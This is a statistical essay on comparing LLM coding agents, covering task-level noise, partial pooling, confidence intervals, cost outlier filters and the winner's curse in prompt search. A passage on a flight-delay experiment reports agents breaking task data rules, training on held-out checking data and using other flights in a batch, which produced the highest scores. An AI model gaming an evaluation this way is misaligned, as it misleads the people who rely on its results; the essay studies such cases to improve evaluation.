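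In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends two refinements for comparing several agents. Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between comparisons. For example, if agents A and B differ, C can't be equal to both. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to measure how closely the tests are related, and Arawjo advises using it only with at least 30 tasks.

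### Wins and losses on DeepSWE

Luu also examined DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks with four trials each. GPT-5.5 passed 67% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54%. GPT-5.5 had more passes on 57 tasks, Opus had more on 22, and they tied on 34.

The overall difference is clear. If the two agents were equally likely to win each task they didn't tie on, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 22 would happen about once in 10,000 experiments. It is much less clear that Opus is really better on any of the 22 tasks it won.

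Suppose GPT-5.5's true pass rate is exactly 13 points higher than Opus's on every task, with 90% against 77% on half of the tasks and 44% against 31% on the other half. If each model tried each task four times, GPT-5.5 would win about 57 tasks, lose 21 and tie on 35, which almost exactly matches the observed counts. Other patterns would fit too, including some in which Opus is better at certain tasks, but there is no reason in the counts to prefer them.

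### Tasks that got worse with skills

The same problem arises when researchers count the tasks on which an addition to an agent seems to hurt performance. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can read while it works. They ran 18 configurations on 87 tasks, three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every configuration improved. But the pass rate fell on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points.

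Each task had 54 trials per arm (three for each of 18 configurations), so a drop of 7.4 points means four fewer passes. The most lopsided split that produces this drop is four passes without skills and none with them, and even then Fisher's exact test on the pooled trials gives a p-value of 0.12.

If the within-task variance is 0.05, run-to-run noise gives each task's delta a standard error of 4.3 points. If skills made no difference on about 30 tasks, chance would then be enough to produce 13 small losses, and the worst would typically be about two standard errors below zero.

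Li and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and concluded that some skills prescribe needlessly heavy methods, displace a better default approach, or lead agents to tools they can't debug. These explanations may be right, but the drops alone don't show that anything went wrong. Stronger evidence would come from repeating the 13 tasks and checking whether the same problems are rarer on tasks where skills helped.

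*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) treats such losses more cautiously, as cases to review. It found that 87 of 947 paired cases got worse with a skill. In some of these, execution was unstable, and in one, the trial with the skill produced no score. In others, the transcripts showed the agent misusing the skill.

### Partial pooling

A team that wants an estimate for each task doesn't have to choose between the task's own noisy delta and the average over all tasks. Partial pooling combines them:

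estimate = average + w × (observed delta − average)

w = v/(v + s²/T)

Here v is the variance of the true per-task deltas, called D in the formula for the aggregate delta. The noise term s², equal to a + b in that formula, is the variance of the difference between one trial from each arm on the same task. T is the number of trials per arm. The weight w is close to one when the true deltas differ across tasks and each task has many trials, and close to zero when most of the spread is noise.

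For the team with the new prompt, v is 0.0225, s² is 0.4 and T is 5, so the weight w is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.08) = 0.22. One task improved by 40 points while the average improvement was 10, so its estimate is 10 + 0.22 × 30 = 16.6 points. If another task had got worse by 20 points, its estimate would be 10 − 0.22 × 30 = 3.4 points, and the best guess would be that the new prompt helps there too. Both estimates have a standard deviation of about 13 points. With 40 trials per arm, w would be 0.69 and the estimate for the first task would be 31 points.

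The team can estimate v by subtracting s²/T from the variance of the observed per-task deltas. If the result is negative, the team uses zero, and every task gets the average as its estimate. With 20 tasks, this estimate of v is rough. In the example, its standard error would be about 0.033, which is more than v, so the team could hardly tell whether the prompt's effect differs between tasks.

Partial pooling changes little when effects vary widely across tasks. The ten largest gains in SkillsBench averaged 67 points, so the per-task deltas have a standard deviation of at least 18 points. With a standard error of 4.3 points per task, w, the weight on a task's own result, would be about 0.95, and the drop of 7.4 points would become about 6. That estimate would still have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so harm on that task would be likely but not certain.

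### Intervals for a few dozen tasks

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues found these intervals too narrow in small samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests of each length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

Bootstrap intervals were too narrow as well. The usual intervals were also too narrow in paired comparisons, and in tests with groups of related questions even with clustered standard errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found coverage of around 92.5% for samples below 50, even at moderate accuracies.

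Intervals for single tasks can be much worse. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports a simulation based on real results of agents that operate computers. With three trials per task, the usual interval contained the true pass rate only 25% of the time. Agents passed or failed many tasks consistently, and the interval has zero width when all three trials have the same result. The Wilson interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

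Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval as an alternative to the Wilson interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates these probabilities using the results. After ten passes in ten trials, its 95% interval is 72% to 99.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one agent is better than another. For eight passes in ten against five in ten, this probability is 91%, while Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35.

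The 91% depends on the starting assumption, which treats a 50-point gap as quite plausible. When the arms differ only by a small prompt change, small effects are much more likely, so 91% is too high. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian results depend on such assumptions. When they simulated agents that tended to do well or badly, the method's coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

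Arawjo agrees that the usual and bootstrap intervals fail in small samples, but prefers Bonett and Price's interval to the paired Bayesian method for paired pass/fail results. In Arawjo's simulations, their interval had better worst-case coverage and took much less time to compute. The Bayesian method also performed worse above about 125 tasks.

The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each count of disagreements and two to the number of tasks before applying the usual formula. Suppose that in a suite of 72 tasks, agent A solves 12 that agent B fails, and B solves 8 that A fails. The observed difference is 5.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from −7 to +18 points.

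Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, and the paper advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100. That advice would rule out the intervals in both the physics benchmark and UserSWE. But for an average over 37 tasks with roughly normal scores, a bootstrap interval is only about 5% too narrow and contains the true value about 94% of the time. The error matters more for pass/fail results, very high or low pass rates, and suites of 10 or 20 tasks.

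### Averages and kinds of task

Some researchers object to averages because they can hide real differences between kinds of task. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways for an agent to store and retrieve information. With one model, a graph of linked facts did best at answering questions about long conversations, strategies distilled from earlier attempts did best on simulated household tasks, and a simple keyword index did best on coding. An average over all these tasks would hide that the best method depended on the task. The comparison is imperfect because the distilled-strategy method can't run on conversations, but each of these benchmarks has well over 100 tasks or questions.

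Luu found DeepSWE's overall score useless for choosing a model, because only one of the benchmark's 113 tasks seemed even vaguely similar to work Luu had done in the past year. A significance test can show that GPT-5.5 is better on tasks like those in DeepSWE, but not that those tasks resemble anyone's own work.

Dividing a suite by kind of task is risky because small groups produce misleading results. Suppose a new prompt improves every task by 10 points, and a team splits 40 tasks of medium difficulty into eight groups of five. With five trials of each task per arm, a group's average delta has a standard error of about 13 points, and the chance that at least one group appears to get worse is 86%.

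Li and colleagues report that skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7 points. They suggest that skills help more where models have seen less relevant material in training. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish that the benefit differs by subject. Each of the eight subjects has only 5 to 16 tasks, and gains vary greatly from task to task. Based on the published averages, the probability that chance alone would produce at least this much variation between subjects is about one in six or higher.

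A result for a group of tasks is more convincing when the researchers chose the group before seeing the results. They then know how many comparisons they have made, and they can't move a boundary to make a difference look larger. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested skills on web-development tasks that the benchmark had already labelled easy, moderate or challenging. Skills lowered the pass rate on easy tasks by 4.0 to 10.7 points across models, and the interval excluded zero for every model. The loss on easy tasks is fairly convincing because the groups existed beforehand and the result recurred across models.

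The paper also concludes that the harm is concentrated on easy tasks, which requires a test of the difference between easy and hard tasks. A significant loss in one group and no significant loss in the other don't show that the groups differ. If scores fall by 8 points on easy tasks, with a standard error of 3, and by 2 points on hard tasks, with a standard error of 5, only the loss on easy tasks is significant. But the difference between the two losses is 6 points, with a standard error of √(3² + 5²) = 5.8, so it could easily be chance.

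Groups of tasks chosen after seeing the results can still give a team ideas to test. A team that notices a loss on database tasks can run new trials on them, or write new database tasks if it wants to know about such tasks in general. It can also plan ahead, using the first two trials of each task to look for patterns and the other three to test them. If the pattern was only luck, the new trials will show no loss on average.

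*SkillBuffBench* (2026) releases its per-task results in full so that tasks on which skills hurt are not "averaged away". This lets readers like Luu pick out the tasks that resemble their own work. Researchers can publish the same kind of table while limiting their claims to the overall difference and a few groups of tasks they chose in advance, with a correction for the number of tests.

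## How outlier filters change cost and time comparisons

In a set of ten trials, one trial can change the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points, but it can change the average cost by any amount. A single extremely expensive trial can therefore change which of two agents looks cheaper. Researchers often remove extreme trials or report an average that gives them less weight, and either choice can reverse the comparison.

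### Why costs have a long upper tail

Every trial has a minimum cost, because the agent must at least read the task and write an answer. The cost has no natural maximum, since an agent can retry a failing command, wait for a slow server or repeat itself until the harness stops it. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent called Trae five times on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a limit of 200 turns per trial. (In each turn, the model writes some text and calls one or more tools.) The median trial took about 42 turns, but in 19 of the 500 trials the agent made the same tool call at least ten times in a row.

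Long trials cost disproportionately more than short ones because these agents resend the whole record of the trial to the model at every turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, the model reads one unit in turn 1, two in turn 2 and so on, for a total of T × (T + 1)/2 units over T turns. It reads 820 units in a 40-turn trial and 20,100 in a 200-turn trial, which is about 25 times as much text for five times as many turns. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but it still grows faster than the number of turns.

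*Prompt-Induced Waste*, a preregistered study of 4,644 coding trials, found that trials with a lot of redundant checking took three times as long as clean ones and cost 18 times as much as the median clean trial, but did not succeed more often. Prompts that demanded maximum certainty led to extra test runs, so a filter that removed the most expensive trials could have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

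In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for faults in synthetic recordings of car interior noise, running ten trials for each combination of task and configuration. On one task with 50 recordings, the agent used a mean of 794,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,225,000. On another task, one configuration used a mean of 394,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 406,000. They explain that a single trial dominates such results and that readers should treat them with caution.

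The ten trials averaged 794 thousand tokens with a standard deviation of 1,225 thousand, so the largest must have used between 2.5 and 4.3 million. At the upper end of that range, the other nine would have averaged about 407 thousand. When the agent also had a file of recommended detection thresholds, its average was 360 thousand. This is 55% below 794 thousand, but the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. Without the largest trial, the reduction might have been only about 12%. If the standard deviation really is one and a half times the mean, detecting a 10% difference would take about 3,700 trials per arm.

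### A comparison that depends on one trial

Suppose a team runs two configurations ten times each on the same task.

| Configuration | Tokens used in each trial (thousands) |
|---|---|
| A | 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 105, 106, 300 |
| B | 96, 100, 103, 105, 107, 108, 110, 112, 114, 125 |

A costs 120 per trial on average and B costs 108, so B looks 10% cheaper. Without A's trial that cost 300, A's average falls to 100 and B looks 8% more expensive. The median cost is 101 for A and 107.5 for B, which makes B 6% more expensive.

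The filter also changes how certain the result looks. With all 20 trials, the difference of −12 has a standard error of 20, so it isn't evidence that B is cheaper. Removing one trial, the one that cost 300, changes the difference to +8 with a standard error of 3.1, which is a statistically significant increase (t-test, p = 0.02).

If we compare every trial of A with every trial of B, B uses more tokens in 72% of the pairs and fewer in 25%. Both calculations reflect real differences, because B usually costs slightly more but A occasionally costs far more. Which one is cheaper in the long run depends on how often A has a runaway trial. If A's ordinary trials average 100 and its runaway trials use 300, A and B cost the same on average when 4% of A's trials are runaways. A had one runaway trial in ten, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 40% for its true rate. B had none, but its true rate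 could still be as high as 28%. Ten trials per configuration are too few to show which has the lower average cost, whatever filter the team uses.

### Why a three-standard-deviation filter keeps the outlier

A common filter removes any trial more than three standard deviations from the mean of its arm. In arm A, the standard deviation is 63, so the upper limit is 120 + 3 × 63.4 = 310, and the filter keeps the 300. It would have kept the trial even if it had used 3 million tokens, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. In a sample of n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. The proof is short:

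1. Let d be the distance from the mean to the extreme value, and suppose the value lies above the mean. Deviations from the mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d.
2. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here each would be −d/(n − 1), and their squares would add up to d²/(n − 1).
3. All n squared deviations therefore add up to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d² × n/(n − 1).
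4. The sample variance s² is the sum of squared deviations divided by n − 1, so s² is at least d² × n/(n − 1)².
5. Rearranging gives d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

A value can lie at most 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean of five trials, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven. A three-standard-deviation filter can therefore never remove anything from an arm with ten or fewer trials. With eleven, it can remove a trial only if the other ten are almost identical. Applying the same filter to all 20 trials together would give an upper cutoff of 247 and remove the 300.

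A quartile-fence filter avoids this problem because a single extreme value barely affects the quartiles. It removes values that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) outside the quartiles. If the quartiles are the medians of the lower and upper halves, they are 98 and 105 for arm A. The upper fence is 105 + 1.5 × 7 = 115.5, so the filter removes the 300. For arm B, the quartiles are 103 and 112 and the upper fence is 125.5, so the filter keeps the 125, which is just below the fence.

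But many programs calculate quartiles by interpolating between neighbouring values. This lowers B's fence to 123.5, so the filter removes the 125 and B's average falls to 106. B then looks 6% more expensive than A instead of 8%. Readers can't reproduce such a result if the report says only "we removed outliers".

### Which average answers which question

A team can use an average that gives extreme values less weight instead of deleting trials. The table shows six averages for the example. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest trial in each arm. The capped mean, which statisticians call winsorized, replaces each of those trials with its nearest neighbour. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the trials. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the costs and converts the result back.

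| Average | A | B | B compared with A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120.0 | 108.0 | −10% | What will many trials cost in total? |
| Median | 101.0 | 107.5 | +6% | What does a typical trial cost? |
| Trimmed mean | 101.3 | 107.4 | +6% | What is the average without the extremes? |
| Capped mean | 101.1 | 107.3 | +6% | What if the extremes were only as large as their neighbours? |
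| Interquartile mean | 101.5 | 107.5 | +6% | What does the middle half cost on average? |
| Geometric mean | 111.5 | 107.7 | −3% | By what factor do costs differ, averaged over trials? |

A budget depends on the mean, because the total bill is the mean multiplied by the number of trials. If these ten trials were representative, 1,000 trials of A would use 120 million tokens. A team that budgeted with the median would expect 101 million, about 16% too few. The median is more useful to a developer who wants to know how long a normal request takes.

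A cap at a fixed amount can show how the agents would compare under a limited budget. If the harness stopped every trial at 150 thousand tokens, A would average 105 thousand and B would still average 108 thousand. A would then be slightly cheaper, provided the team counts a stopped trial as a failure unless the agent has already finished the work.

The ratio of geometric means suits costs that vary by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. When both configurations attempt the same tasks, it equals the geometric mean of the per-task cost ratios, so a 20% saving counts equally on a $0.10 task and a $10 task. The ratio therefore describes changes in efficiency well, but it does not predict the total bill, because a 20% saving on the $10 task saves a hundred times as much money.

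### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

The interquartile mean came into AI evaluation through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often by playing video games. Researchers usually train each algorithm only three to ten times on each game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a few games could dominate the mean score. For example, two algorithms scored above 50 on a James Bond game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median is too insensitive, because an algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

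Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is more precise than the median. When they compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had raised by 10%, they needed about 100 runs per game to show the improvement with medians, and fewer with the interquartile mean. With normally distributed scores, the median needs 57% more trials than the mean for the same precision, while the interquartile mean needs 20% more. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this advantage over the median as a reason for using the interquartile mean.

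The interquartile mean was designed to handle outlying games as well as outlying runs. If a team applies it to pooled agent costs and a quarter of the tasks cost far more than the others, it leaves out every trial of those tasks, and those trials may account for most of the total cost.

The interquartile mean is also unsuitable for pass/fail results. If an agent passes a share p of its trials, its interquartile mean is 2p − 0.5 when p is between 25% and 75%, so a 10-point difference between two agents in that range becomes 20 points. Above 75%, the interquartile mean is always 100%, so an agent that passes 80% of its trials would look as good as one that passes 95%.

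With very few trials, even the interquartile mean remains sensitive to outliers. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the formula for three runs: multiply the middle value by 1 and each of the other two by 0.25, then divide the sum by 1.5. For costs of 100, 100 and 300, the interquartile mean is 133, between the median of 100 and the mean of 167.

### What medians show about deleted context

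Agents resend a growing record at every turn, so deleting old parts of it might save money. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with 42 deletion rules, which differed in what they deleted, how much and how soon. Two agents attempted 100 tasks once under each rule, and the researchers compared the results with five runs without deletion. They reported medians for cost and trial length because both had long tails and some trials reached the 200-turn limit.

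The confidence intervals for cost came from a paired bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, as in the Terminal-Bench analysis, but the quantity estimated was the median cost with deletion divided by the median cost without it. The difference in cost counted as significant if the interval for this ratio excluded 1.

Whether deleting old text lowered the cost depended on how the researchers priced input tokens. In 42 comparisons, the agent always kept its last two turns intact. When all input tokens had the same price, deletion lowered the median cost in 26 of these comparisons, significantly in six. But providers charge much less for the start of a prompt if it exactly matches the start of the previous prompt, and deleting old text breaks the match from that point on. When matching text cost a tenth of the normal price, deletion didn't lower the median cost in any of the 42 comparisons, and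 it raised the cost significantly in 26. For the other agent, Mini-SWE-agent, deleting all old tool output made the median trial 29% cheaper with uniform prices and 20% more expensive with the discount.

This discount can matter more than any outlier filter. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, one model did the same flight-delay job for about $0.08 through the pi harness and $1.86 through Claude Code, based on list prices. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input qualified for the discount.

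If the harness stops a trial at 200 turns, the cost of finishing it is unknown, and the mean cost is lower than it would be without a limit. The median is unaffected as long as fewer than half the trials reach the limit.

The median can also hide expensive trials. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all tool output older than two turns, the median length of Trae's trials rose by 73%, to about 74 turns, and 29 of the 100 trials reached the limit. If those 29 trials had stopped at 100 turns, the median would have been the same but the bill would have been much lower. The researchers report how often trials reached the limit, but a team planning a budget would also need the mean.

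They caution that their intervals cover only variation from the choice of tasks, because each deletion rule ran only once per task. The intervals seem to cover more than that, because resampling tasks also captures most run-to-run noise. They miss anything that affected a whole run at once, such as a change in the software that served the model.

A failing agent can also look better on cost. When the researchers deleted every turn immediately, Trae never saw the results of its own actions. On every task, it listed the same directory until it reached the limit. It solved none of the tasks but used only about half as many tokens as usual. With uniform prices, this was the only immediate deletion rule that made either agent cheaper.

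### A cost increase on unsolved tasks

Failed trials can also make an agent look more expensive. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of two coding agents with a single tool that runs code. They tested the agents on 93 computing tasks and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, with three trials of each task per arm. The restriction made Claude Code 24.6% cheaper on the computing tasks and Codex 19.9% cheaper on SWE-bench, and both savings were clearly significant. But it raised Claude Code's average cost on SWE-bench by 14.4% (p = 0.12).

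The cost increase was very uneven across tasks. The restriction made 44 of the 100 tasks cheaper, while the cost of one task rose by $2.33. On the 49 tasks that the agent usually solved with every set of tools, the average cost rose by only 4.1%, so it must have risen by roughly 20% on the other 51. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the extra cost came from long, unsuccessful attempts rather than from an added cost on every edit.

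This explanation is plausible, but the split doesn't prove it. Tasks that an agent often fails may also be larger and need more editing, which was awkward with the single tool. Neither the 14.4% nor the 4.1% is significant, and a fair test would compare the increases in the two groups directly. The restriction clearly affected successful work, since Claude Code wrote 44% more output tokens on the 49 solved tasks.

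The percentages and p-values also measure different things, because the percentages are changes in the mean, while the p-values come from the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks. Claude Code's average input tokens on SWE-bench rose by 26%, with a p-value of 0.75. This p-value indicates that increases did not generally outrank decreases. It does not show that chance explains the rise in the mean, because a few huge increases can raise the mean a lot while counting only as the highest ranks. A paired permutation test on the mean, or a bootstrap interval for it, would assess that rise directly.

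The researchers handled one source of cost noise well. The price of an agent's first turn depends on whether the provider has recently processed the same instructions. They corrected for this by raising unusually low amounts of discounted text to the arm's median. This is a form of capping, but it corrects for noise with a known cause, and they also reported the result without it. With no discounts, the two significant savings were still 24.4% and 17.8%.

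### Rule-breaking trials at the top of the ranking

Outliers can also be suspiciously good. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 trials broke the task's data rules. In five, the agent trained its program on labelled data meant only for checking progress. In the other five, the program's prediction for a flight depended on the other flights in the same batch. The ten trials included the seven highest scores in the experiment.

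The researchers give the main results under four exclusion rules.

| Trials removed | Trials left | Gap between highest and lowest averages | Median standard deviation | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 0.0098 | 0.0133 | 0.8293 |
| Trained on the checking data | 307 | 0.0098 | 0.0111 | 0.8036 |
| Used the rest of the batch | 307 | 0.0095 | 0.0117 | 0.8293 |
| Both | 302 | 0.0095 | 0.0107 | 0.7695 |

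Removing all ten changed the best score a lot but barely changed the gap between the averages. It also reduced the typical standard deviation by a fifth, which lowers the number of trials needed for a comparison by about 35%.

The researchers conclude that their central comparisons don't depend on the exclusion rule. That is true of the overall gap, but the rule changes which harness leads on each model. With all trials included, Hermes has the highest average on both. Without the rule-breaking trials, OpenCode leads on GLM-5.3 Flash and pi leads on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The exclusions removed more trials from Hermes than from the others, including four of the five GLM-5.3 Flash trials that used the checking data for training. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences between the leading harnesses were within the noise.

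Filtering by score would have been a poor way to find the violations. One of the forbidden programs scored 0.7116, below the starting program. The researchers also tried a simple screen that flagged any trial whose score on the checking data was more than 0.03 above its hidden-test score. This screen would have removed two trials that followed the rules and missed two that broke them.

The researchers traced how every program used the data and read every suspicious case, clearing seven. A team that inspects only surprisingly good results will leave violations with ordinary scores in the data. If one arm scores higher on average, the team will also inspect that arm more often.

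### Broken trials, violations and genuine extremes

Whether a trial belongs in the average depends on what caused the result, not on how extreme it is.

| What happened | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The test setup failed | The container never started, or the grader crashed | Exclude or repeat the trial, and report the number |
| The agent broke a rule | It trained on forbidden data | Count it as a failure, or report violations separately |
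| The agent behaved badly but within the rules | It repeated one command until it ran out of time | Keep the result and the cost |
| The agent achieved nothing | It returned the starting program unchanged | Keep the result |

Yang and colleagues left trials with a broken environment out of the pass rate, but counted a trial that reached the 60-minute limit as a failure. This distinction is right if the agent caused the delay, but if a server outage caused it, the trial provides little evidence about the agent. Telling these cases apart requires checking the logs, because the two trials can have identical times. Failures caused by memory limits are similarly ambiguous, because either the agent or the test machine may be at fault.

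Violations should still be counted in the results, because users need to know how often they happen. The flight-delay experiment reports both the share of trials that produced a usable program and the average quality of those programs. The share was 92% with GLM-5.3 and 96% with GLM-5.3 Flash, but the difference was not significant.

### How a filter favours one arm

Keeping only successful trials can make a better agent look more expensive. Suppose an old agent and a new agent each attempt five easy tasks at $1 each and five hard tasks at $3 each. Both spend $20 in total, or $2 per task, but the old agent solves only the easy tasks while the new one solves all ten. Averaging only the successful trials gives $1 for the old agent and $2 for the new one. Dividing total spending by the number of solved tasks gives $4 per solution for the old agent and $2 for the new one.

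Restricting the comparison to tasks that both agents solve is fairer because it compares the same work. But it leaves out any task where a change turned a cheap success into an expensive failure, which is the sort of harm the team might be looking for.

Even an identical filter can affect two arms differently. Suppose both have the same mean cost and log-normal distributions, but the standard deviation is 50% of the mean in one arm and 100% in the other. In large samples, quartile fences calculated separately for each arm would remove 3.5% of trials from the less variable arm and 6.5% from the more variable one. The averages would fall by about 6% and 20%, so the more variable agent would look about 15% cheaper even though both cost the same. The removed trials would all be valid results from the upper end of an ordinary long-tailed distribution.

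Trials can also be missing when no filter is applied. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task. In one part of the comparison, the median cost was $0.04 for Codex, from four trials, and $0.73 for Claude Code, from only two completed trials. One of those two used the most expensive model in the study. The median of two values is their mean, so it doesn't protect against an unusual trial, and part of the gap may reflect which trials were completed. Token counts also differed by about a factor of five, so Claude Code probably did use more tokens, but the size of the price difference is much less certain.

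### Setting the rule before seeing the results

The results in the worked example range from a 10% saving to an 8% increase. A team that chooses its filter after seeing these numbers can pick the answer it prefers, even without meaning to. It should decide in advance which average suits its question, what counts as a broken trial, and whether to repeat or exclude broken trials. If it uses a statistical filter, it also needs to choose the exact formula beforehand and decide whether to calculate the limits from each arm separately or from both together.

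Whoever reads the logs should not know which configuration produced them. Otherwise they might blame the same crash on bad luck in the new configuration and on a real fault in the old one. Reruns should also follow the same rule in every configuration, because rerunning failed trials in only one gives it extra chances to succeed.

The results should include the number of trials removed from each arm, the reasons, and the comparison with and without those trials. In the worked example, the team could report that B's mean was 10% lower than A's (108 against 120 thousand tokens), but that the difference was only 0.6 standard errors and depended on one A trial that used 300 thousand tokens. B's mean was 8% higher without that trial, and its median was 6% higher even with all trials included. The trial should stay in the main result if the log shows that the agent got stuck in a loop. If the log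 shows that the test machine restarted halfway through, the team should remove the trial but still report both figures.

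## Thirty ways of instructing one agent, and a gain that did not repeat

A team that tries many configurations and reports the best can mislead itself as easily as one that picks an outlier filter after seeing the results. In September 2026, a programmer tried 30 ways of instructing the same coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, in Rust from the public specification. Twenty-six of the conditions were prompts. One was a default with no advice on testing, and the other 25 added an instruction such as "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes". The remaining four conditions gave the agent a skill about testing. Each condition got 80 trials at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a higher setting, for a total of 4,800. A trial succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

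No condition did wildly better than the rest, and the default came ninth.

| Place | Condition | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short testing skill by the programmer | Agents almost never did the independent re-checks it asked for |
| 2 | Property-based testing (checking general rules on generated inputs) | Every agent chose the Proptest library |
| 3 | Proptest | Mostly weak tests, but some real bugs found |
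| 4 | ACL2, a theorem prover | Proofs mostly about properties that hardly mattered |
| 5 | Kani, a tool that checks Rust code against stated properties | One non-trivial bug caught in 160 trials |
| 6 | "Make no mistakes" | No visible difference from the default |
| 7 | Audit and fuzz (test with random inputs) the risky areas | Agents mostly ignored the instruction at medium effort |
| 8 | Audit the finished code | 151 of 160 agents claimed to find a problem and changed the code |
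| 9 | Default | Ordinary tests |

The programmer warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order. ACL2's place is especially doubtful, because its score leaves out trials that ran out of memory. In most conditions the agents barely used the technique the prompt named, and wrote ordinary tests instead. With the fuzzing prompt, only 10 of 160 agents generated well-formed random inputs, though half of those 10 agents found real bugs.

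The winning skill didn't work as intended either. In one trial, the agent correctly saw that Zstd's reversed bit order was a likely source of bugs, but it tested for them with data that read the same in both directions, so a backwards implementation passed.

The programmer had written down six predictions beforehand, each with a confidence level. The first was that test-driven development would do worse than the other conditions (55%). The other five were that formal methods such as theorem provers (52%), the instruction "Make no mistakes" (95%) and three published testing skills (55% to 65% each) would not do better. The programmer marked all six as correct. If the predictions were independent, all six would be correct only about 6% of the time at those confidence levels, so the programmer was too cautious, got lucky or marked the predictions leniently.

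The predictions didn't say how large a lead would count, which left room for leniency in judging them. "Make no mistakes" and two formal tools scored slightly above the default. It was still reasonable to call the first prediction correct, because the trials looked like random draws from the default at every level the programmer examined.

### The best of thirty

If all 30 conditions had the same true pass rate, their scores over 160 trials each would still differ by chance. The expected gap between the best and worst scores would be about 4.1 standard errors.

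| True pass rate in every condition | Standard error of one score (points) | Expected gap, best to worst | Winner's expected lead over the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 16 | 8 |
| 20% or 80% | 3.2 | 13 | 6 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.4 | 10 | 5 |

At a pass rate of 50%, someone who compared only the best and worst conditions, as if they had chosen that pair in advance, would typically get a p-value of about 0.004. With a correction for all pairs, the gap between the best and worst conditions would have to be about 21 points to be significant.

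Comparing every condition with the default is safer, but even if no instruction made any difference, at least one of the other 29 would beat the default by a seemingly significant margin in about 25% of such experiments. All 29 comparisons also use the same default score, so if that score happens to be low, every instruction looks better than it is.

For this reason the default should get more trials than each alternative. The best ratio between the two is the square root of the number of alternatives, here about 5.4. With about 750 trials of the default and 140 of each alternative, the standard error of each comparison would have been 4.6 points instead of 5.6 on the same budget.

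In practice some instructions probably are better than others, which makes the winner's lead partly real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If the candidates' measurement errors are independent, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average by:

κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of one candidate's score, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.04 for 30. If the instructions' true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner of the 30 would appear about 10 points above the average condition but would really be less than 4 points above. Partial pooling makes the same correction.

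Small test sets make the problem much worse. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that rewrites an agent's or model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set. They started it from an already strong program on two text-classification tasks. With 16 validation questions, validation scores rose by 25 points on each task, but scores on 600 fresh questions rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation questions, the gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points on the validation set and 0.8 and 1.9 points on the fresh questions.

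The overstatement is sometimes smaller. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. For random search on mathematics, they estimated that the winning prompt's score was too high by 3.1 points on average. But they measured this bias against a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts' scores, in which a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The 3.1 points therefore include the winner's real advantage over its rivals. They also chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging the results over ten random splits. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this average in all four combinations of subject and tuning method.

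Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible if the candidates cost the same to use, since the team has to pick something. But it is a mistake to expect that candidate to score as high when it is tested again.

### Were any of the differences real?

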